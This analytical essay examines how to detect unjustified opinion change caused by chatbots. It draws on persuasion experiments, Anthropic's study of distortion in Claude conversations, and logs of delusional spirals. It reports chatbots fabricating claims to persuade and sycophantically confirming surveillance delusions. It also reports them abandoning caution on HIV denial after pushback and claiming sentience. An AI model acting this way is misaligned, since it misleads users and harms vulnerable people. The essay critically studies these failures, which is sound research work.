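Persuasion is influence on someone's beliefs or actions that they could, at least in theory, resist. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Both kinds of chatbot output are likely to convince a user to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or habit. Rationally persuasive output does so with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage the quality or independence of the user's decisions.

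Learning and persuasion overlap. A campaigner who changes a voter's mind by showing her an accurate report has persuaded her and taught her something. A study of drift needs to determine whether the reasons justified the change, and a chatbot conversation can produce an unjustified change even if nobody meant to persuade. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that their two categories are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who, in the same session, cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about his body.

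Philosophers disagree more deeply about manipulation. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) surveys the rival accounts. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In 1996, Noggle defined it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice at hand.

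The two accounts differ on drift that nobody notices. Suppose a user reads accurate, balanced answers for a month and turns against rent control without realising that her view has changed. She wasn't aware of the influence, which is what worries Susser and his co-authors. But her beliefs are no worse than before, so on Noggle's account she wasn't manipulated. Noggle seems right about this case, since people forget where they learned most of what they know. Manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, either. Nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet most people call them manipulative, and a chatbot that repeats a point until the user gives in does so openly. Susser also co-wrote the 2024 paper, whose definition of manipulative output doesn't mention hiddenness.

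Definitions of manipulation also disagree about intent. Noggle's 1996 definition requires an attempt, and the philosopher Claudia Mills requires the manipulator to know that the reasons on offer are bad. A language model that invents a study probably meets neither condition. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the problem by defining manipulative outputs instead of manipulators. Michael Klenk, another philosopher, requires only that the influencer disregarded whether the method reveals good reasons to the target, a standard that could apply to a careless company. Only a definition that doesn't depend on intent is practical for log analysis, because a transcript records what the model wrote, not what anyone wanted from it. The exception is a hidden instruction from the operator to favour one side, which the company would have on file but an outside researcher usually wouldn't.

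The accounts also differ over answers that are true but one-sided. A summary that mentions only the studies against rent control consists of relevant facts, so it could pass as rational persuasion under the 2024 definition, unless omission counts as misrepresentation. Under Noggle's account, it could easily count as manipulation if someone slanted it on purpose, because it draws the reader's attention away from evidence that matters. The encyclopedia raises the same doubt about nutrition labels, which are accurate, though the choice of what to print on them might still be manipulative.

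### How far a study should move her

Bayes' rule gives an exact meaning to "by about as much as it should", at least for factual claims. Take the claim that rent caps reduce the number of flats to let, and suppose the user gives it a probability of $p_0 = 0.30$. The model then tells her about a study that found a reduction. Studies of this kind find one 80% of the time if caps really cause it and 20% of the time if they don't, so the result is four times as likely if the claim is true. That ratio is the likelihood ratio, $L$. Her new probability $p_1$ should satisfy

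$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times L$$

Her starting odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 4 gives 1.71, which is a probability of 0.63. If she goes from 0.30 to 0.63, she has learned exactly as much from the study as its evidence supports.

If the model invented the study, she has no new evidence, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should stay at 0.30. But she read the same paragraph, so she still moves to 0.63 and types the same messages. No stance classifier, however accurate, can tell the two cases apart from her messages alone.

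She might still have been reasonable, depending on what she knew about the chatbot. Suppose it invents one in five of the studies it cites, always in support of the claim, and the rest are real and correctly reported. Her chance of hearing about a supportive study is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.84 if the claim is true, and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.36 if it is false. The ratio falls to 2.33, and she should move to 0.50. A user who trusts every citation and moves to 0.63 has moved too far, even when the study is real.

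True but selected evidence can mislead as much as invented evidence. If there are two equally strong studies, one on each side, they cancel and she should stay at 0.30, but a model that mentions only the supportive one moves her to 0.63. The same problem arises when the model picks from a large literature. Suppose there are ten independent studies and the model always reports a supportive one if it can find one. Even if caps have no effect on supply, there is about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one of the ten finds a reduction. Hearing that such a study exists is then almost no evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.12, and justifies a move only to 0.32.

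People can also count the same evidence twice. If the model describes one study in two ways and the user thinks they are two studies, she multiplies her odds by 16 instead of 4 and ends at a probability of 0.87.

All this concerns a factual claim, but a stance on rent control also depends on values. Suppose a cap benefits sitting tenants by 1 unit and, if it shrinks supply, harms people looking for a flat by 2 units. Someone who counts both groups equally should support the cap as long as she thinks the chance of a shrinking supply is below 0.5. Someone who counts sitting tenants double should support it at any probability short of certainty. If the same study moves both users from 0.30 to 0.63, the first will switch sides and the second won't, and both are being reasonable.

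A chatbot could also change how much weight a user gives to different considerations, for instance by asking the user to picture an elderly tenant facing eviction. Bayes' rule doesn't apply to that change, because an imagined scene has no likelihood ratio. The request isn't obviously manipulative either. The encyclopedia gives the example of the Golden Rule, which involves imagining being on the receiving end of an action and which few would call inherently manipulative.

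### Models told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive, suggests that they persuade mainly by supplying information, much of it accurate. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom for three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. Each person rated their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and rated the statements again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, and compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

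The typical condition moved people 9.4 points toward the model's assigned position. Hackenburg and colleagues report that a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. Giving models personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

The researchers also randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did drawing out people's own views before arguing. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

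The most natural reading of the results is that extra facts caused the extra persuasion, but the design doesn't prove it. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also change a model's tone, structure and confidence. The correlation of 0.76 between claims and persuasion also has a very wide interval, from 0.05 to 0.99.

A version of GPT-4o with web search then checked 466,769 claims for accuracy. It scored 81% of them above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, which the researchers counted as accurate. The remaining fifth or so is close to the rate of invention in the Bayesian example above. Accuracy fell where persuasion rose. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The March 2025 version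 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the conditions that the researchers predicted would persuade most, models made 22 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or six or seven, were inaccurate.

False claims seem to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of Llama to use fabricated information. It made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive (0.7 points less, which could easily be chance). In 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, the study's senior author, David Rand, suggests that a model pushed to supply more facts starts with accurate ones, runs out, and begins making things up. A company could therefore reduce the falsehoods without making its model less persuasive, but a user can't tell from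 the conversation when the model ran out of accurate facts.

In the first experiment's month-long follow-up, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained, which is three to four points if the immediate effect was about 9. Neither the part that lasted nor the part that faded shows whether people learned or were misled. People can remember a false statistic as well as a true one. A perfect Bayesian would keep the whole change until new evidence arrived, but ordinary people forget good reasons and hear the other side from their friends.

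Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports on a commentary by the political scientist Lisa Argyle about this experiment and a companion one. She calls persuasive, politically biased fabrications "a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance". Her description fits what someone could build, but it is less clear that it fits ordinary chatbots. Every model in the persuasion conditions had instructions to change minds, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people will sit through long political arguments without being paid.

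It is harder to tell whether people also learn more. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a chatbot that helps voters compare parties largely agreed that they had gained more understanding of the political landscape, with a median of 5 on a seven-point scale, but the study did not test their knowledge. Daily chatbot users had 2.4 times the odds of reporting a higher gain than people who rarely or never used one, and people with a positive attitude to AI also tended to report larger gains, so the answers may partly reflect how much people like chatbots.

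*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) examines changes in political knowledge and in confidence separately. It concludes that users' engagement and political efficacy (roughly, the belief that one can understand and take part in politics) matter more than the model's explanations. Separating the two measures is useful because someone who becomes more confident without knowing more has probably not learned much. To detect selective evidence, a quiz would also need facts that favour each side, because a user who has learned only the facts that favour the chatbot's side may know more than before and still have the wrong overall picture.

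### Checking the model's claims

Analysts can look for unjustified drift in logs by checking whether the chatbot's factual claims were true. This requires the chatbot's messages, a program to extract the claims, and another to check them against outside sources. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that this is feasible at scale. On a sample of 198 messages, the automatic accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

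This test depends least on the user, so it avoids having to work out what she believes. It also catches the invented study, which her messages can't reveal. But a checker that searches the web would send fragments of a company's private conversation logs to a search engine, so the company would have to remove identifying details or search a stored copy of the web.

The test cannot detect selective use of evidence. As Rand puts it in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". An analyst could try to catch omissions by comparing the answer with a reference list of the main findings on each side, but someone has to write that list, and on a disputed question people will also disagree about what belongs on it. The test can also raise false alarms. If one of 22 claims is wrong and the user never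 relied on it, her change of mind may be justified.

Accuracy scores are also little help in judging the moral part of an argument. No one can look up whether "a family that has lived somewhere for twenty years has a claim to stay." A program will either skip such sentences or score them. Scoring them is worse, because the score will reflect whatever the checking model tends to output about housing.

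### Comparing the change with the quality of the reasons

If users are learning, they should move further after strong arguments than after weak ones. To test this, an analyst needs many conversations on the same proposition and a rating of how strong the model's arguments were. The raters must not see how far the user moved, or they may judge an argument strong because it worked. Users who move 0.3 steps after strong arguments and 0.05 after weak ones are responding to reasons, but if they move 0.3 steps after both, the cause is something other than the strength of the arguments.

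Existing experiments are discouraging. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models on conversations that had already proved persuasive, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, but persuasion didn't change significantly. Participants apparently didn't notice the difference, and many couldn't have without looking up the claims. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a very confident tone shifted people's views more than a hedged one did, though confidence alone is a poor reason to believe something.

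Responding to confidence can be reasonable, because confident people often do know more, but the habit may fail with a chatbot. The quality of the reasons also depends partly on who is asking, which is a confounder. A user who demands sources gets better arguments and may be harder to move, which could make good arguments look ineffective. The test also describes only groups, so it can show that users in general respond to reasons but not whether a particular user did.

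On moral questions, impartial raters are hard to find. Someone who favours rent control will tend to find the arguments for it stronger. The analyst can recruit raters from both camps and keep only the arguments they agree about, but then the test covers mostly easy cases. Philosophers haven't settled which kind of reasons matters either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories on which manipulation interferes with a person's response to reasons must still specify whether those reasons are objective, subjective, moral or of some other kind.

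### Asking for the other side

An analyst can also test whether the model would have argued just as well for the opposite conclusion. If it would, its good case is little evidence of which side is right. The analyst replays the conversation on the same model version with the user's opening view reversed, then compares the strength of the two answers. After the first turn, the analyst has to invent the reversed user's replies, so the test is most reliable for the opening answer.

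Models can argue both ways. In the companion experiment, which AIhub also describes, researchers told chatbots to change voters' attitudes to presidential candidates, and the chatbots succeeded in either direction. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, chatbots raised and lowered belief in the same kinds of conspiracy theory by similar amounts. A theory can't be both true and false, so at least one group of participants moved away from the facts on average.

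But these chatbots were told which side to argue. A good debating coach can also argue either side, and we don't conclude that the coach's facts are worthless. In logs, it is more useful to look at what the model does without such instructions. If a supporter and an opponent of rent control ask the same question and each gets a detailed case for what they already think, the model is being sycophantic, and neither user has much reason to become more confident.

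The replay test can detect a model that tells people what they want to hear, but its serious weakness is that a consistently biased model passes. Suppose a company has tuned its chatbot to oppose rent control whatever the user says. In the replay, the chatbot gives both users the same answer, as it would if the evidence really pointed that way. Scientific American quotes Rand as saying that, in the companion experiment, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made far more inaccurate claims, which hints that slant and inaccuracy can go together. Adding an accuracy check would catch some of this bias, but not a slant built from true statements.

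When a question has no agreed answer, a chatbot isn't at fault for arguing both sides well. If asked whether cities should cap rents, it should be able to make the case for current tenants and the case for people still looking for a home. The analyst should ask whether the user saw both cases before she changed her mind, which is far easier to check in the log than which case was better.

### Checking and later endorsement

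The remaining test is to check what the user did with the answer. She might have asked for a source, raised an objection, or defended her new view in a later conversation with reasons of her own. Biswas and Lin found that users do check and challenge answers, so there is behavior to measure, but the test needs long conversations or linked sessions.

A log that shows no fact-checking is weak evidence that the user didn't check, because she may have opened a newspaper in another tab. A visible check is also weak evidence if she only asked the same chatbot whether it was sure. Her endorsement of the new view is a worse test, because if the model misled her successfully, she will endorse the view sincerely, and more firmly the better it misled her. She might give her friends excellent reasons that come from a study the model invented.

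A user's endorsement counts for much more after she learns what was wrong with the answer. A company could run a correction on a consenting panel, like the one in the study by Costello and colleagues, by showing members what the chatbot left out and asking for their views again. If the rent-control user still opposes the cap after reading the omitted studies, her change of mind has held up against the missing evidence. If she goes back to supporting it, the original answer had moved her further than it should have. The correction must be balanced, or the second answer will only reflect the side she heard last.

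This is the most promising of the tests for moral questions because it relies on the user's own values and doesn't require a verdict on who is right about rent control. The "disempowerment" standard in the study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues also relies on the user's values. But the test assumes that those values stayed the same. If a year of conversations has made the user care less about sitting tenants, she will approve of the change now, though she would not have before, and it isn't obvious which judgment should count.

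### A change that the user is happy with

That leaves the claim that an unjustified change is a harm even if the user is content. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between harm caused by the outcome of persuasion and harm caused by the process. In their example of a bad outcome from a sound process, someone is rationally persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it. A bad process can also lead to a good outcome. If an invented study convinces the user that caps reduce supply, and this happens to be true, her view is now more accurate, but she has no good reason to hold it.

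On many accounts, manipulation harms a person's autonomy to some degree whatever the outcome. The encyclopedia tests this with a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner, is tempted to go back, and stays away only because a friend manipulates her. She is better off, and the friend's act seems justified on balance, but it would still have been better to help her without manipulation. The example supports the idea that manipulation can wrong someone without making her worse off, but it doesn't show that she was harmed, so the claim about autonomy is better stated in terms of wrongs.

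Some philosophers would reject even this. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation leaves people able to make their own choices, and so has little to do with autonomy. Sophie Gibert thinks that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. Noggle's 2025 account fits chatbots better than most. It holds that manipulation is bad because of the mistakes it induces, and a user who moves from 0.30 to 0.63 because of an invented study has made a mistake whether or not anyone intended it. Critics doubt that the badness of a mistake can explain why manipulation feels like a violation. That objection may matter less for a chatbot's errors, which are often more like faults in a product, such as a road missing from a map.

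A user's contentment is weak evidence if it depends on not knowing. If she would be angry to learn that the study never existed, she isn't really content with how she reached her new view, even if she is happy with the view itself. She probably is content if the news wouldn't bother her because she had better reasons. Most users will never find out which is true of them, because nobody goes back to tell them about the study.

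Even if users were fully informed and content with their changed views, that wouldn't settle the matter in politics, because those views affect other people. If 10,000 people in a city come to oppose a rent cap because of a chatbot's slanted summary, and all of them are happy with their new view, the cap's loss still falls on tenants who never talked to the chatbot.

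## What large studies of real conversations have found

The main large studies of ordinary conversations each record only part of what an analyst needs to find stance drift. The closest to complete is *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

The researchers wanted to know how often a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or having acted against their values. In the paper's example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland (reality distortion), pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she wouldn't have done so herself (value judgment distortion), or draft a public comment that she submits although it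 misstates her position (action distortion).

This excludes some cases of stance drift and includes some cases without it. If accurate answers taught her that the land was a forest and she turned against the project, her stance would have drifted without any distortion. A badly worded public comment needn't involve any change in her opinion.

A transcript seldom shows a person's values or what she did after the conversation, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. They compared it to a doctor's potential to harm a patient, which exists even if the doctor behaves perfectly, because the doctor controls prescriptions and knows more than the patient. They called a distortion "actualized" only when the transcript contained signs that it had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message she had sent.

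### How the conversations got their ratings

The sample contained 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 62% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers used Clio, so they worked from ratings and summaries instead of reading the chats. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance to the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or about 7%. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of the three kinds of distortion in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

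For reality distortion, the rating is "none" if Claude gave accurate information and admitted uncertainty, "mild" if it let a wrong statistic pass, "moderate" if it endorsed a questionable belief, and "severe" if it confirmed a delusion or invented information. Under the instructions, the rater considers how much is at stake, how confident Claude sounds and whether the user pushes back, and ignores deliberate role-play.

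The scale mostly describes Claude's side of the conversation, so it gives little evidence of whether the user's stance changed. If Claude confirms a conspiracy theory to one user who has believed it for ten years and to another who first heard of it that morning, the two conversations can get the same rating.

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus matched 74% of these 350 labels exactly and came within one level on 96%. The 96% is less impressive because, on a four-level scale, a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". With only one human labeller, the study could not measure how often two people would agree.

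The researchers also tested the screening step on 5,000 conversations that users had sent in as feedback. It discarded about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion, which probably made the published rates slightly too low.

### How common distortion was

The table combines rates from the paper with rates that Anthropic charted in its summary of the study. The mild and moderate figures are approximate.

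| | Reality | Value judgment | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 47 |
| Moderate potential | 1 in 245 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 113 |
| Severe potential | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Actualized | 1 in 2,100 | None found | 1 in 5,600 |
| Usual course of the conversation | Escalating | Stable | Stable |

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind.

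Actualized reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations and actualized action distortion in 0.018%. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because someone who acts on bad advice may never return to say so. They found no actualized value judgment distortion, but they could have found it only if a user had recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation.

The figures could also be too high. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and about 720 of them, or 0.048% of the full sample, were flagged as actualized distortion. If the classifier for actualized distortion wrongly flagged 5% of the conversations in that group where no distortion had occurred, false alarms would make up nearly half of the 720. The researchers had only a handful of genuine cases to test the classifier on. They reasonably argue that an error-prone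 classifier would have flagged many spurious cases when they searched for examples, but that doesn't establish its error rate.

Potential for distortion was most common in conversations on personal subjects. It was moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, 5% on society and culture, and 5% on health. The rates in Anthropic's chart are somewhat higher, at about 9.5%, 6.2% and 5.6%. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounts for some 40% of conversations. An argument about rent control would presumably fall under society and culture, but that category also includes conspiracy theories, and the published rates don't separate the two.

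Opus also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it, and being in a vulnerable state. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300. All four conditions were associated with higher rates of distortion, and users who treated the chatbot as an authority or were attached to it were the most likely to show signs that distortion had actually happened. Because Opus produced both sets of ratings from the same transcript, a dramatic conversation may have scored higher on all of them, which would make these links look stronger than they are.

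### When the chatbot agrees with the user

The most common mechanism of reality distortion was flattering agreement with what the user already thought. The next most common was false precision, in which Claude gave specific answers to questions nobody could answer, such as what an absent partner was feeling. Outright invention was rare. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that someone was watching them, and Claude treated social media activity and technical glitches as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

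This is reinforcement, which directional drift can miss almost completely. For example, a user might half believe that her neighbours are spying on her (+1) and end up certain of it (+2). Her directional drift is 0 if the analyst scores Claude's "CONFIRMED" as +1, but +1 if the analyst scores it as +2. The result depends on how finely the analyst grades the chatbot's enthusiasm.

Drift is even harder to measure when a user's story grows. The users in this group began with a suspicion and came to believe in networks of relatives, colleagues and intelligence agencies. Much of the change consisted of new beliefs, and a user who first mentions the intelligence agencies in her thirtieth message has no earlier stance on them to compare. A program that tracked only "my neighbours are watching me" might score her at +2 throughout and detect no drift.

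Sharma and colleagues report that in most conversations with reality distortion, the potential for distortion grew as the conversation went on. This finding comes from summaries. The researchers used Clio to sort the 7,200 conversations into 132 clusters, then used Opus to flag cluster descriptions that mentioned escalation. Every conversation in a flagged cluster counted as escalating, whether or not it escalated itself. The researchers also warn that the summaries weren't always faithful to the transcripts. Blind ratings of the first and last parts of each conversation would measure escalation better.

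Sometimes the gap between user and model closed because the model moved toward the user. In a cluster about unproven medical claims, on subjects such as vaccines and the denial that HIV causes AIDS, Claude dropped its initial caution after users objected, while the users' positions did not change.

The signs of actualized distortion include remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" and "the puzzle pieces are fitting together". In these remarks, as when they award a delta on r/changemyview, users report a change of belief in their own words. But only some users make such remarks, and one who has just understood a correct explanation of her tax bill might type the same thing. The classifier can distinguish her from a user with a distorted belief only by judging whether what Claude said was true. That is fairly easy for a claim about secret surveillance but much harder for a claim about the effects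 of a rent cap.

This study could therefore miss almost all ordinary political drift. Its definition of moderate reality distortion includes biased information that could skew a person's view of the world, so a lopsided summary of the evidence on rent control might qualify. But that summary would be counted in the same total as a chatbot confirming someone's suspicion about the neighbours, and the total would not show which way people's opinions on housing had moved.

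### Whether users minded

Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which shares its text with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on more than 500,000 of these rated conversations. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The pattern held in every subject area, so harsher ratings of failed computer code don't fully explain it. Users may like being agreed with.

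Approval fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted on the advice and regretted it. It stayed above average for actualized reality distortion, where most users went on believing what Claude had told them. This is consistent with people not noticing when a chatbot misleads them, but the evidence is weak because a rating covers a whole conversation, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who rate conversations aren't typical. The paper also reports low approval for actualized value judgment distortion, but that figure deserves little weight because the researchers say they could find no positive examples when they developed that classifier.

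High approval matters because companies use human ratings to train their models. They commonly build a preference model, a program that predicts which of several answers people would like best, and train the chatbot to score well on it. To test whether this rewards distorting answers, the researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw them out, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and let one of Anthropic's preference models choose among them. Choosing by preference made distorting answers neither much more nor much less common, though the program that graded the answers was noisy, which may have hidden a small effect in either direction.

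Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) directly measures changes in mood, not stance, within a conversation. From about 4.5 million conversations, Anthropic kept the 131,484 (2.9%) in which people wanted emotional support, personal advice or companionship. Where the user had sent at least six messages, Claude scored the feeling expressed in the first three and last three on a five-point scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). In coaching, counselling, companionship and relationship advice, people ended slightly more positive than they began.

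Anthropic finds the absence of downward spirals somewhat reassuring, but acknowledges in a footnote that the usual order of a conversation could produce the same result. People tend to open with the problem. Someone who begins with "I've been crying all week" and ends with "so what should I put in the email?" has gone from very negative to neutral, but may feel no better. The study also didn't follow individuals, so it can't show whether any improvement lasted.

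A more positive mood also doesn't show whether the chatbot influenced someone for better or worse. A user who asks whether her partner is manipulative, hears that he is, and decides to leave may sound much happier by the end. Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations. The users who gave a thumbs up to answers that distorted their view of reality would probably have scored well on mood too.

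The study compared users' words at the start and end of a session and released only averages. A study of stance drift could do the same.

### A rise during 2025

The feedback conversations also go back further than ordinary chats, which Anthropic keeps for a limited time. In them, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to the new models, because the rate rose over several months instead of jumping on the release date.

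Part of the rise came from people increasingly sending feedback on personal matters, but the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or more vulnerable people may have started sending feedback.

Better models could produce the same trend even if the number of conversations that worry researchers stayed the same. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 feedback conversations show potential for distortion and 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, the same 50 are now among 800 conversations, and the rate rises from 5% to 6.25%. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next. That would be hard to reconcile with a real increase in distorting answers, unless people were also asking Claude more of the questions on which it tends to agree too readily.

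Signs of actualized distortion rose in the summer of 2025 and fell again by the end of the period. A trend in real harm ought to appear in this measure, but neither the rise nor the fall is strong evidence of one, because these cases are rare and the classifier for them is the least tested.

### Nineteen complete histories

Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time. Hicke and Tomlinson, OpenAI and *The Lock-in Hypothesis* followed people for longer or linked their chats to surveys, but neither they nor the outside groups in Anthropic's pilot measured stances.

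A much smaller study covers a long period and includes what people said they believed. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm in connection with a chatbot. The standard psychiatric definition of a delusion is a fixed belief that doesn't change in response to contrary evidence. Some of the 19 believed that their chatbot was conscious, and others believed that they had discovered faster-than-light travel or had supernatural powers.

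The researchers found participants through a survey, a support group called the Human Line Project, and journalists who had reported on such cases. They left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the sample has no harmless conversations for comparison. It therefore can't show how common such episodes are or what chatbot behaviour sets these conversations apart from harmless ones. Most of the messages whose model is known came from conversations with GPT-4o.

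The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "the user endorses a delusion" and "the chatbot claims to be sentient". Google's Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes to every message, using the three preceding messages as context. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5%. The paper gives the share of chatbot messages with some form of flattery or affirmation as more than 70% in one passage and more than 80% in another.

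These percentages are rough. In a random check of 280 labels, Gemini marked the code as present in 49 cases and the majority of three human raters did so in 25, with only 19 cases in common. If that held for every code, the true rates would be about half the published ones, but agreement varied widely between codes. For two sensitive codes, the researchers read every flagged message and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. A few people also heavily influence the pooled rates, since one participant wrote or received 31% of the messages and two accounted for nearly half.

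The study's strength is that its logs follow users across conversations, in one case over more than 1,000 days. One user started by asking for career advice, moved on to spirituality and romance, and began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of its characters after the chatbot wrote love letters in that character's voice. An analyst who saw only the last conversation in either log would find someone already convinced and couldn't measure the change, because the user's starting position would be missing.

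Some participants also carried the chatbot's persona from session to session. One asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, pasted the text into several new conversations and kept refining it. In a single transcript, that text would look like the user's own opening statement, though a chatbot had written it. The model's replies would then seem to echo the user, when both were repeating an earlier chatbot answer.

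Two of the histories look more like stance drift than the rest. In one, the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics led a participant to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. In the other, a participant brought articles and other people's accounts that contradicted the idea of a conscious chatbot. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and convinced the participant that discovering something secret had put them in danger. In most of the remaining histories, the user and the chatbot built up the belief together, and it is hard to tell which of them started it.

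Moore and colleagues also found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. The researchers present these as correlations. A person already absorbed in a conversation is more likely to say "I love you" and to keep talking, so the declarations may reflect that involvement instead of causing it.

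ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, because a user can edit an earlier message or ask for a new answer. The researchers kept only one branch of each tree, so even a complete history omits some messages. They also left out hidden entries, which can include material that influenced the chatbot's replies. The discarded branches might be useful for studying influence, since some record different answers to the same question. But users usually ask for a new answer because they disliked the first, so the choice between the two is not random.

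### Who influences whom

Histories this long let researchers test whether the chatbot's statements come before the user's or after them. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) did this with nearly the same set of messages from the same 19 people. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion. It labeled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing one.

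Their statistical model predicts each label from the earlier ones. If $P$ is the probability that a user's next message endorses a delusion, then

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta_{CH}\,z_{CH} + \beta_{HH}\,z_{HH}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the person's usual level. The term $z_{CH}$ rises each time the chatbot endorses a delusion and fades with each of the user's turns, and $z_{HH}$ does the same for the user's own delusional messages. The two $\beta$ values weight these terms. A second equation predicts the chatbot's messages in the same way. Because $z$ accumulates and fades, several delusional messages close together have a larger effect than the same number spread out.

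| Influence | Strength ($\beta$) | Turns until half has faded | Average effect in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The average effects are on the equation's logarithmic scale, so an effect of 0.38 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 1.5, and 1.09 by about 3. The largest effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so, presumably because its earlier answers remained in the text it was continuing. If so, starting a new conversation should weaken the effect, unless the user pastes in the old persona.

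Mehta and colleagues conclude that users cause sharp, brief changes in the chatbot, while the chatbot has a weaker but longer-lasting influence on users. The second half of this conclusion needs some care, because the chatbot's influence overtakes the user's only between the second and third turns after a message, and by the third turn a single message from either side changes the odds by about 10% or less. The average effects of 0.38 and 0.24 also have overlapping margins of error. The evidence that the chatbot perpetuates its own statements is much better than the evidence that its influence outlasts the user's.

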